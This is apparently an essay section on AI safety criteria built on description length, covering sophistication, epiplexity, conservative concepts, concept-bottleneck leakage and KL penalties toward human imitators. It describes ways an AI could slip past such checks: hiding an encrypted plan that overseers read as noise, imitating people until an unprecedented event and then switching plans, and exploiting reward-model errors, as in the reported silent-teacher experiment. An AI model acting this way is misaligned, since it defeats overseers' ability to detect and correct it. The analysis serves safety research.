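Some strings do have high sophistication. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a string that records, for each program shorter than n bits, whether the program ever halts. The string is 2^n − 1 bits long, but its complexity is only about n, because it can be reconstructed from the number of programs that halt. One runs all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. No computable function of n bounds the time this takes.

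Sophistication measures extreme running time. Let B(n) be the longest time that any halting program of at most n bits runs. Antunes and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic terms in both the value and the slack, the sophistication of x is the smallest n for which some near-shortest program for x finishes within B(n) steps. So if a string has a sophistication of 1,000 bits, no near-shortest program can produce it until about the time that the slowest halting programs of 1,000 bits finish.

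The minimal sufficient statistic therefore carries information about which programs halt. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi showed that anyone who could find it for every string could solve the halting problem. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) proves that the statistic of a single string is enough to decide halting for all programs up to a length that depends on the string. It also proves that the statistic can contain some noise unrelated to halting, so it doesn't fully separate structure from noise.

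Antunes and colleagues report that a near-minimal model of x can be computed from the first part of a single number, the count of halting programs as long as the shortest program for x. The statistic may therefore describe little that is distinctive about x. If the plan of a bridge and the genome of a virus both had high sophistication, their "structure" could largely be the same facts about short programs, with little information about bridges or viruses.

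Nikolay Vereshchagin responded by admitting only strong models. A model S is strong if a short program that halts on every input can compute S from x. The set of strings with 100 ones is strong, because a program can measure the length of any string, count its ones and list the matching set. Models built from halting information generally aren't strong, since computing the model from x may require an unpredictably long search. Antunes and colleagues describe later results in which sophistication can be much larger when restricted to strong models. Some statistical experiments have a non-negligible probability of producing strings with high sophistication under this restriction, so this version doesn't give nearly all strings a low score.

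But using only strong models doesn't remove the dependence on language. The set {x}, which contains only x, is always strong because it is trivial to compute from x. Bloem and his co-authors point out that a language can therefore still make {x} the only sufficient model, as in the example with the ten-bit charge.

### Several descriptions may be right

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans also doubt that there is a single correct boundary between structure and noise. They consider a digital image of Monet's *Impression, Sunrise*. One could model it as an image, a painting, a Monet or this particular painting. Each successive model includes more of the detail and leaves less as noise. Nothing in the file makes one of these levels the right one.

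They support this with an argument about sources of data. Suppose a machine uses random bits to choose one of many programs, then uses more random bits to generate data from that program. The data came from both the chosen program, which may be long, and the whole machine, which may be simple. A measure of the structure in the source would have to give one number for both. A second sample might settle which description is useful. The details of the program are worth including in the model if the second sample comes from the same program, but not if the machine chooses again for each sample.

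An AI's side effects raise the same question. Suppose a chemical plant leaks into a river. "A leak", "a leak from this plant" and "a leak that killed these fish" are all correct descriptions. The right one for a safety criterion depends on what people need to prevent, not on how many bits each description takes.

They accept other parts of the theory, and still find it useful to compare models by the length of their two-part codes and to test whether x looks typical of a given model S. The test uses the randomness deficiency, log2|S| − K(x|S), where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S. If x is a random member of S, the chance that its deficiency exceeds d bits is less than 2^(−d). A jazz recording would be an extremely untypical member of a set of paintings, so the test can reject that set as a model of the recording without deciding which other model is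 best.

A safety criterion could use this test if designers described the acceptable outcomes in advance and rejected any result that looked atypical of them. The random positions of sand grains would then not count against a result. But the deficiency also depends on the reference machine, so a 30-bit difference between languages could determine whether a result is rejected, as in the test for a fair coin. The designers would also have to choose the set of acceptable outcomes, the decision the theory was supposed to avoid.

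### Letting an observer decide what is noise

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a measure that would be high for the swirling patterns that form when cream mixes into coffee. Ordinary sophistication stays low throughout the mixing, so they smoothed each picture of the cup to remove fine detail and measured the complexity of what remained, which they call apparent complexity. In their simulations with interacting particles, apparent complexity rose as the swirls formed and fell as the cup approached a uniform mixture. They also proved that it never becomes large if the particles don't interact.

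The obvious objection is that someone has to choose the smoothing method. They reply that physics suggests a natural choice, because particles interact with their neighbours in space and observers see large features more easily than small ones. This is a better reason than most for preferring one encoding, but smoothing could easily remove a small feature that matters, such as a fatal blood clot in a picture of a person.

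The coffee cup also shows that limiting structure doesn't necessarily limit harm. A uniform mixture has little structure, and so would a city that an AI had ground into evenly mixed dust. A criterion that limited only the structure of the outcome would allow the city's destruction. To prevent this, it would have to penalise lost structure as well as new structure, much as Turner's penalty counts both losses and gains in attainable utility.

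Aaronson and colleagues suggested that limiting the computing time of the programs might make sophistication both measurable and large enough to be interesting. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of this sort, intended for choosing training data. They start with a random source of data X and a time limit T. Among all programs P that can both calculate probabilities and produce samples within that limit, they choose the one that minimises

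|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over data from the source. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of X, which is the structure that an observer with this much computing time can find. The average number of remaining bits is the time-bounded entropy, which the observer can treat only as noise.

A pseudorandom generator can turn a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits that look like coin tosses. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, and an observer with unlimited time could find the seed by trying every one. But for observers limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that such output has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, with an error that depends on the strength of the generator.

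Time limits can also create structure. Conway's Game of Life has very simple rules, and an observer with unlimited time could predict a pattern by simulating every step. An observer with less time does better to learn the recurring shapes and how they move, which takes a longer program. This avoids the problem that made sophistication useless for practical objects, because "run the rules for as long as necessary" is no longer an available model. The proven lower bounds on epiplexity are still weak. Assuming that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove only that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. The larger values they report come from measuring neural networks.

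The researchers estimate epiplexity by training a network on the data and measuring roughly how many bits of information the network learns from it. One method adds up how far the network's loss at each training step exceeds its final loss. Another trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. This second method is more rigorous but harder to calculate. The two often rank datasets similarly, though the first usually gives larger values. For each computing budget, the researchers look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest two-part code.

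### What epiplexity depends on

The formal definition of epiplexity still fixes a universal machine, so it still depends on the description language. It also selects the program with the smallest total description length, with no slack for near-ties. Suppose one program is 20,000 bits long and gives a total of 1,000,005 bits, while another is 500,000 bits long and gives a total of 1,000,000. The epiplexity is 500,000 bits, but a language that made the longer program ten bits longer would reduce it to 20,000. Large datasets should make such near-ties less common, because small differences in how well two programs predict each item add up.

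Other choices matter more in practice. The time limit determines which regularities count as structure, and the type of network and the training method determine which of those regularities the estimate can detect. Engineers can state these choices, and an auditor can repeat the measurement with different ones. But the definition also needs a probability distribution over data, and a safety criterion may have to be applied to a single unprecedented effect. To apply the definition there, someone would have to specify what else could have happened and how likely it was.

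The result also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, considers a simulator that generates examples of financial crises. A learner who sees only the examples may have a lot of structure to discover. If the learner also receives the simulator's source code, the epiplexity of the same examples can fall sharply, because a short program can now refer to the code. Two overseers with identical computers could therefore disagree about how much structure an AI had created if only one of them had seen the AI's plans.

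Observers can also miss structure because they lack knowledge. A well-encrypted file looks random to anyone with limited computing time and no key. If an AI's overseers penalized it only for structure they could detect, it could store an encrypted plan of any length with almost no penalty, because they would classify the file as noise. A faster computer wouldn't help them unless it could break the cipher, but with the key they could decrypt the file and find the structure.

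## Restricting an AI to simple and narrow concepts

Impact penalties and limits on structure apply to an AI's effects, whatever its goal. Designers could also restrict the goal itself, so that an AI asked for something produces an ordinary instance of it. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Yudkowsky suggests teaching the AI a concept that is simple and covers as few instances as possible. "Simple" again means that the concept has a short description, so the choice of description language can affect what the AI makes.

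### The burrito problem

Suppose someone wants a burrito that is safe to eat, and shows an AI five burritos and five other things. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, the rule need not exclude poisoned burritos unless one of the other things was a poisoned burrito. The person could add a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the rule may still allow one with ricin, and if they add that too, it may still allow one with radioactive iodine.

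Yudkowsky hopes that a narrow rule would exclude some dangers nobody thought of. The five burritos all happen to be harmless, so a rule that fits them closely may exclude poison. The rule can't be so narrow that it accepts only those five arrangements of molecules, because the AI could then never make a sixth burrito. It also has to describe the burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

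He applies the same idea to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, instead of building it with nanomachines. If an unusual step seemed much better than the alternatives, the AI would flag it for a person to check.

### Odd numbers or primes?

Yudkowsky illustrates the trade-off between simplicity and narrowness with numbers. A person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits these examples, but it also includes 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower, and "primes from 3 to 19" is narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as possible but isn't simple.

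A two-part code measures this trade-off in bits. The first part describes the concept, and the second part picks out each example from the concept's N members, which takes log2 N bits per example. The psychologist Tenenbaum calls the same idea the size principle in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. If someone draws n examples at random from a concept with N members, the probability of those examples is 1/N^n, so smaller concepts that contain the examples explain them better.

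Consider a made-up language for sets of numbers from 1 to 100. It takes 5 bits to name one of 32 properties, 12.3 bits to name a range and 21.9 bits to list any four numbers:

| Concept | Members | Bits for the concept | Bits for the four examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 5 | 22.6 | 27.6 |
| All primes | 25 | 5 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 30.0 |
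| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 17.3 | 11.2 | 28.5 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 21.9 | 8 | 29.9 |

The four examples favour "primes from 3 to 19" over "odd numbers from 3 to 19" by 4 × log2(9/7), or about 1.5 bits. If "prime" took two more bits to encode than "odd", the odd numbers would score better overall by about half a bit, and the AI would accept 9 and 15. Such a language would be quite ordinary, since a program can tell whether a number is odd from its last binary digit but needs a loop to test whether it is prime.

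Each further example that fits both concepts adds 0.36 bits in favour of primes. Six examples therefore outweigh a two-bit difference between languages, but a 50-bit difference takes 138 examples, and the 747-bit difference between the lambda calculus and combinatory logic would take about 2,060. The margin grows much faster if the concepts differ more in size. The four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 12 bits.

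The table also shows that a two-part code isn't very conservative. "All primes" wins because naming a range adds 12.3 bits to the description but shortens the encoding of the four examples by only 7.3. Designers could make narrowness count for more by scoring each concept as its description length plus w × log2 N, where w = 4 gives the totals above. But whether any value of w selects the intended compromise, "primes from 3 to 19", depends on how many bits the language needs to name a range. In this language no value does, because "all primes" beats it when w is below about 6.7 and the bare list beats it when w is above about 5.7. If naming a range took 8 bits instead of 12.3, "primes from 3 to 19" would beat every other concept in the table for any w between about 4.4 and 11.

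By the same arithmetic, poison is hard to exclude. Suppose the clause "and not poisonous" takes 30 bits. If half of the things the AI would otherwise count as burritos are poisonous, the clause shortens the description of each safe example by one bit, so 30 examples offset its length. If only one in a thousand is poisonous, it takes about 21,000 examples. A narrow concept is therefore least likely to exclude a danger that is rare among the possible instances.

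### Which language do people use?

If the aim is to learn the concept a person had in mind, the natural choice is a description language in which concepts are about as simple as people find them. Tenenbaum showed eight people examples of an unknown number concept and asked how likely other numbers were to belong to it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted powers of two and rejected nearly all other numbers.

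His model averaged the predictions of 5,083 possible concepts, weighted by the size principle and a prior that gave "odd" and "prime" the same weight. It accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A model that used only the narrowest concept accounted for 47%, and it generalized less than people did from a single example or from several that followed no neat rule.

Ellis (2023) used the same ratings to compare description languages in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. A language model proposed up to 100 concepts for each set of examples, and Ellis weighted them by a prior and by how well they explained the examples. Concepts written in English predicted people's ratings well, especially after he fitted the prior to human judgements. Concepts written in Python did significantly worse, even with a fitted prior. In a related result, *LLMs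 model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that language models matched human learning of logical rules better than symbolic models with built-in logical operations did.

These results favour a natural language over a programming language for this purpose, but they concern abstract concepts such as "powers of two". Ellis deliberately left out concepts that depend on perception, such as "dog", and "burrito" also depends on perception.

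### Green and grue

More examples can separate odd numbers from primes because one set is larger, but no amount of past data can separate "green" from "grue", a colour word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. All the emeralds people have seen so far are both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they make different predictions about emeralds that nobody observes before t.

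Defining "grue" in English takes a date, t, and a second colour. If these add 20 bits, a simplicity prior favours green by about a million to one. But suppose another language has basic words for grue and for bleen, which means blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Its speakers would define green as "grue if observed before t, otherwise bleen", and their prior would favour grue by the same ratio. Observing another billion emeralds before t wouldn't change either ratio. Comparing the languages' interpreters doesn't help choose between them either, because one short rule translates in each direction. For an AI, t might be the day people stop checking its work.

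According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the grue puzzle shows that learning from experience requires a distinction between predicates we can extend to new cases and predicates we can't. Goodman based the distinction on entrenchment, or how much people have used a predicate in past predictions. They have used "green" in many and "grue" in almost none. He thought a category is right because of this record, however people came to use it.

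Entrenchment could supply a description language. If a concept's length were −log2 of its share of past predictions, a concept that appeared in one prediction out of a thousand would take about ten bits. This language would be hard for developers to rig, since they can't change the record of past predictions. But it would penalise every new concept, including good ones, and preserve old mistakes. The record is also ambiguous, because every past use of "green" came before t and so fits grue equally well. It also isn't clear whose predictions should count, since an AI could soon make more predictions than people ever have.

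The rival answer is that some properties are objectively natural, meaning they reflect divisions in the world and not just human interests or habits. Chemical elements are the standard example. If green is natural and grue isn't, the grue speakers have chosen a bad language. This would give designers a reason to reject some languages, but it doesn't help much with deciding which burritos are safe to eat, because "safe to eat" depends on human bodies. Nothing in chemistry groups botulinum toxin, ricin and radioactive iodine together while leaving out beans.

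Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that no solution to the riddle has won wide acceptance in 70 years. He adds that anyone can make a whole theory look simple by inventing a symbol Ξ and writing all its laws as Ξ = 0. He would allow only formulations whose basic quantities people can measure directly, with a central value and an unbroken margin of error. For example, if a clock can't show whether t has passed, an instrument may still report a narrow band of green, but the same reading means "either grue or bleen", which are two separate values rather than one unbroken range.

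This requirement gives a reason to prefer green that doesn't rest on habit. As Scorzato acknowledges, it still leaves considerable freedom in choosing the basic quantities. It also can't settle a two-bit difference between "odd" and "prime", since people can check both equally well.

### Optimisers find the disagreements

A slightly wrong concept may do little harm in an AI that only classifies what it is shown, but an AI that searches for the best option can end up choosing a case where the concept is wrong. Suppose a person meant primes from 3 to 19 and the AI learned odd numbers from 3 to 19. If the AI picks one of its nine numbers at random, it will be wrong two times in nine. If it looks for the number with the most divisors, it will always choose 15, which isn't prime.

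*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If its concept of a screwdriver doesn't restrict size, it may make tiny ones because they are cheaper to make. The paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when an objective ignores some variables, optimising it often pushes those variables to extreme values.

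A conservative concept limits this search, but Arbital warns that a powerful optimiser may still find a dangerous instance within it. One suggested safeguard would reject any instance that is the only one with some other property the AI was looking for. Whether an instance is exceptional in this way would depend on the AI's world model and conceptual language, so the safeguard would also depend on the encoding. It might also reject everything, because any event the AI plans is unique in being the one it planned.

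### Asking instead of choosing

The AI doesn't have to pick one concept. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could include only unambiguously positive instances. They describe KWIK ("knows what it knows") learners, which keep all plausible hypotheses, classify an object only if the hypotheses agree, and otherwise ask a person.

With the five concepts in the table, such a learner would ask about 9 regardless of how many bits "prime" takes. Each answer rules out at least one concept, so at most four questions would leave only one. The learner could also distinguish green from grue, if both were on its list, by asking about the first emerald it saw after t.

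The language still affects which concepts are plausible enough to keep. If the AI keeps those whose totals are within five bits of the best, it keeps "all odd numbers", "all primes" and "primes from 3 to 19", which agree on the original examples and on 7, 11 and 17. With a limit of seven bits, it also keeps the concept that contains only the four examples, so it can't accept any new number without asking. If it keeps every concept that resembles grue, the concepts will disagree about every new object. Taylor and colleagues also point out that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct.

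Asking about borderline cases isn't enough if the AI has learned the wrong concept. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* retells an old story about a network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The borderline cases for such a network might be random images of medium brightness. If it asked about them, people would say that they aren't tanks, and the network would only become more precise about brightness. It would do better to identify tanks, weather and brightness as things the person might have meant, and ask which.

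In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong suggests using unlabelled data to find the alternatives worth asking about. He describes images in which the same digit appears twice, one above the other. People see two features, but a classifier could use any of hundreds of curves and strokes. If new images show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits become the useful alternatives. If the halves of digits vary separately, other features matter. Unlabelled data can therefore help to choose the candidates, but only once it includes images in which the features no longer occur together.

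Another option is to keep a probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, instead of representing doubt as disagreement among separate concepts. Taylor and colleagues, citing Christiano for this idea, say useful guarantees may be possible if the distribution is a mixture that gives some weight to a good distribution. As with an average over machines, a change of language then changes the bound on total prediction error. But the AI needs answers before it can recover from a bad start, and exact calculation with such a distribution would be intractable.

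Christiano also doubted that designers need to build in conservatism. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano (2016) distinguished two ways to define a burrito. One relies on the AI to extend the concept from examples as people intended, which he considered hopeless. The other defines a burrito as whatever a burrito-judging process would accept if given enough time. He argued that an AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can earn a high reward by making things that fit it, so a good learner will become conservative without special instructions.

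Yudkowsky replied that extending a concept cautiously from examples seemed much easier than defining an ideal judge. He also asked whether the AI could seize control of the judging machine or use a poison its builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that much depends on how powerful the judge has to be. If it checks only 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times as much computation to check each one as the AI uses to make it. He thought this would probably be enough, but called finding a winning strategy for the judge the biggest open problem in his approach. A judge can reduce the dependence on description language by rejecting instances where the AI's concept differs from the intended one, but it doesn't help if it approves the poisoned burrito.

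### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Designers can also choose the AI's vocabulary in advance. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a concept bottleneck model as a network in two parts. The first part scores an input, such as a photograph, on each concept in a fixed list, and the second predicts the answer from those scores. People can then see which concepts led to the answer.

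The scores can carry information that their names don't suggest. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that improves its prediction that someone is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but a score with 1,000 distinguishable values can carry almost ten, and the network can use the spare capacity to encode other information. This leakage is hard to notice because it needn't reduce accuracy.

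*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information the predicted concepts carry than their true values do, with one training run for each design:

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

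The energy-based design scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its low score doesn't mean it reasons in human terms. Concept embeddings represent each concept by many numbers instead of one, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that these richer representations tend to leak more. The paper also describes a stricter design that rounds each concept to yes or no before predicting the answer.

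A more direct test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or its class. If a model classifies images by the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test to image sets with 10 and 100 classes, where chance is 10% and 1%. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, although it models how concepts depend on one another. An earlier design leaked strongly because its second part could recover the class from the continuous scores. So designers can reduce leakage, but not just by giving a network's variables human names.

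Human concepts may also leave out information the network needs to predict accurately. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some designs send information around the bottleneck, and removing this bypass can make their predictions substantially worse. Developers then have to accept lower accuracy, allow the extra information, or find more concepts.

### New words for machine concepts

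*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for coining new words. Machines may have useful concepts that people can describe only at length, and a word for such a concept would let people and machines refer to it briefly and combine it with other words.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a word to a model's vocabulary and used examples of the concept to train only the numbers that represent that word. The new words could control flattery, incorrect answers and the length of replies. They also asked the model what each word meant, then tested whether its explanation had the same effect when it replaced the word in a prompt.

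Some explanations worked even though they made little sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a model that learned a word for single-sentence answers and gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking the model for "a lack answer" made its replies substantially shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms. A person would not have guessed this effect from the word "lack", so people may not understand a description even if it is short and made of English words.

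New words also change which concepts count as simple, because naming a concept takes far fewer bits than explaining it. A developer could add a word that makes "safe burrito" as short to describe as "burrito". But a word for a slightly wrong concept would be just as short, and the examples used to teach the word might not reveal the difference.

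## Limiting departure from a model of human behaviour

Developers could derive a description language from human behaviour instead of choosing one themselves. They would train a predictor on records of what people do. If the predictor assigns an action probability p, the action gets a code of −log2 p bits, so more unusual actions have longer codes. An AI could then pursue its goal as long as its behaviour took only a limited number of bits more to encode than typical human behaviour.

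Language-model developers already do something similar. A language model is first trained to predict text, most of it written by people. Reinforcement learning then trains it to earn high scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts people's ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained only to maximise this score may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore typically subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, often a version that has only learned to imitate examples.

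### Counting departure in bits

Let h(y) be the probability that the predictor gives to a response y, and π(y) the probability that the trained AI gives to it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(π‖h) = Σ π(y) log2(π(y)/h(y)).

This equals the average code length of the AI's responses, −log2 h(y), minus the AI's own randomness in bits. An AI that copies the predictor exactly pays nothing. An AI that always gives one particular response pays for that response's whole code, which is ten bits if the predictor gives it a probability of 1/1,024. (Papers often count in nats instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

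If developers subtract β from the reward for each bit, the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ h(y) · 2^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this form and interprets it as Bayes's rule, with the predictor as the prior and the reward as the evidence. As with program length under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of human code halves a response's probability, unless the response earns β more reward to make up for it.

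If two responses earn the same reward, their relative probability under the best policy depends only on the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies this to tests that accept some wrong answers along with the correct ones. For any given question, wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers under the best policy as under the reference model. *GARDO* (2025) considers the opposite case, in which the reference model gives two outputs equal probability. Their relative probability under the best policy then depends only on the reward, even if the reward favours the worse output.

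Developers can also cap the AI's KL divergence from the predictor at a fixed b bits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that staying close to the reference limits how much the probability of cheating can change, but not the direction of the change. The limit can be loose because KL divergence is an average. Suppose the predictor gives some disaster a probability of 2^(−100). If an AI causes the disaster with probability p and otherwise imitates the predictor, its KL divergence is about 100p bits, minus at most one bit for the randomness in whether it causes the disaster. Under a 20-bit cap, it can cause the disaster about 21% of the time.

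Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result about rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward without serving people any better than the base model does, because a small chance of giving a response whose reward is far too high adds few bits to the policy's divergence from the base model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, which don't cause this problem.

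### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The predictor is only a model of people, so an AI can stay close to it while doing things people never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that an AI's KL divergence from the predictor can be small even when its divergence from the person it models is infinite. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and the predictor gives pressing it a 1% chance. The predictor is still a good model, since using it to encode the person's actions wastes only about 0.015 bits per decision. An AI that draws its actions from the predictor presses the button 1% of the time. Its KL divergence is zero from the predictor but infinite from the person.

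Training pushes the imitator to give high probability to what people do, but it can't make the imitator rule out everything people would never do, especially in situations the records don't cover.

### The theorem about novel situations

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, ξ, which is Solomonoff's predictor after it has watched trusted people act for some time. An optimiser tries to maximise a utility function U over a long lifetime, subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from ξ. Cohen and colleagues assume that U captures what people want only imperfectly, and that coming close to its maximum is therefore dangerous.

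Let E be any event that has never happened before. Take any program s that describes how people act, and write a modified program s′. It behaves exactly like s until E happens, then searches for a plan worth more than some target v and follows it. The modification adds at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

bits. These terms cover the following:

| Term | What the added code has to specify |
|---|---|
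| K(U) | The goal |
| K(E) | How to recognise the event |
| K(vξ) | The target times the probability ξ gave to the history so far, which determines when the search can stop |
| d | The search procedure, Bayes's rule and the condition "if E has happened" |

Since s′ is at most Δ bits longer than s, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s. Observing people before E happens can't change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. Every program has such a copy, so when E happens, the copies together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total posterior weight.

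The imitator therefore assigns any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the new plan assigns it. An optimiser that switches to the plan at E incurs a total penalty of at most Δ bits from then on, however unlike human behaviour the plan is.

The modified programs resemble Goodman's "grue", but this matters little for a system that only imitates. If Δ is 600 and the modified programs have no more than their guaranteed share of belief, the chance that the imitator makes the switch is 2^(−600). *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten extinction, including one based on the simplicity of optimal behaviour. But an optimiser allowed to depart from the human model by 600 bits can make the same switch with certainty.

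Even a small limit per action can add up to such a budget. A hundredth of a bit per action comes to 600 bits over 60,000 actions, and the optimiser can save all of it by imitating people until E. The theorem is therefore more worrying for an agent that runs for a long time on one total budget than for a chatbot whose budget resets with every reply.

More human data helps in familiar situations. If E has already happened many times and people behaved as usual, the programs that switch at E have predicted badly and lost their weight. In unfamiliar situations, the penalty for switching is at most Δ, however long the record is. More data raises this penalty only because the record comes to include the simple events, so the events that remain unfamiliar have a higher K(E).

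This increase is extremely slow because reaching a particular time step is itself an event, and some very late steps, such as step 10^100, have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence could be worse. With a 5% limit, an AI could move 5% of its probability to an action that people never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions optimal for the flawed goal become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect model of the person. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

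### Where the reference machine enters

All four terms in Δ are lengths on the reference machine that sets the imitator's prior. Cohen and colleagues never choose a reference machine. In an appendix, they redefine ξ, which amounts to changing the programming language, and say their results still apply because they had not specified a language.

Changing the machine can alter Δ, the number of bits the switch takes, but the invariance theorem limits any increase to about the translation constant, which is 617 bits for a move from the lambda calculus to combinatory logic. If the switch takes 600 bits in the lambda calculus, a budget of 700 bits allows it there but might not in combinatory logic, while a budget of 5,000 bits allows it in both. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of bits, so a budget below Δ isn't necessarily safe.

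A designer could penalise the switch by choosing a language in which "if E happens, do something else" takes thousands of bits to write. But people also change what they do when circumstances change, and such a language would make that behaviour hard to learn.

Changing the machine adds only a bounded amount to the imitator's total error in predicting people. That guarantee covers the situations people actually meet, but an optimiser can wait for other situations or cause them.

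For a real language model, the network and its training data take the place of the reference machine. Developers can still influence code lengths through their choice of data. If they add examples that raise an action's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, its code length falls from about 20 bits to about 10. An auditor with access to the model could detect this by measuring the action's probability before and after training on those examples.

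### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a now outdated language model. The AI they trained wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another network rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Mixtral without further training also served as the reference model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

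The researchers had trouble tuning a fixed penalty per token, so they designed a network that kept to a total KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 nats (14.4 bits) or 20 nats (28.9 bits). They trained four agents with the smaller budget and three with the larger, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

The teacher learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the rating network rated the empty reply a neutral 0.5. With 20 nats, the AI used much of its budget early on to establish mutual silence. Continuing the silence then used little of the budget, because Mixtral assigns high probability to a simple pattern continuing. The AI also used some of its budget once to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rewards. With 10 nats, it couldn't make silence certain, but it used almost its whole budget trying and had moderate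 success.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first model in each pair won:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against untrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against untrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the AI stayed within its budget relative to Mixtral but would have exceeded it relative to real human behaviour.

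Another experiment doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total KL budget, which halved the KL allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Once the AI has used the KL needed to switch to the new behaviour, a longer conversation contains more of that behaviour.

The experiment is good evidence that an imitator can assign only a small penalty to a simple, unhuman pattern, and that an optimiser will find it. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal plans have short descriptions, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The teacher's silence was simple, but not because it was optimal. The AI also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The researchers used only one reference model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty varies between networks.

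Other work has found that KL can be concentrated in a few tokens. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes safety training in which most of the KL comes from the first few tokens of a reply. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. It argues that a per-token penalty then favours changing the short final answer rather than the long reasoning that precedes it.

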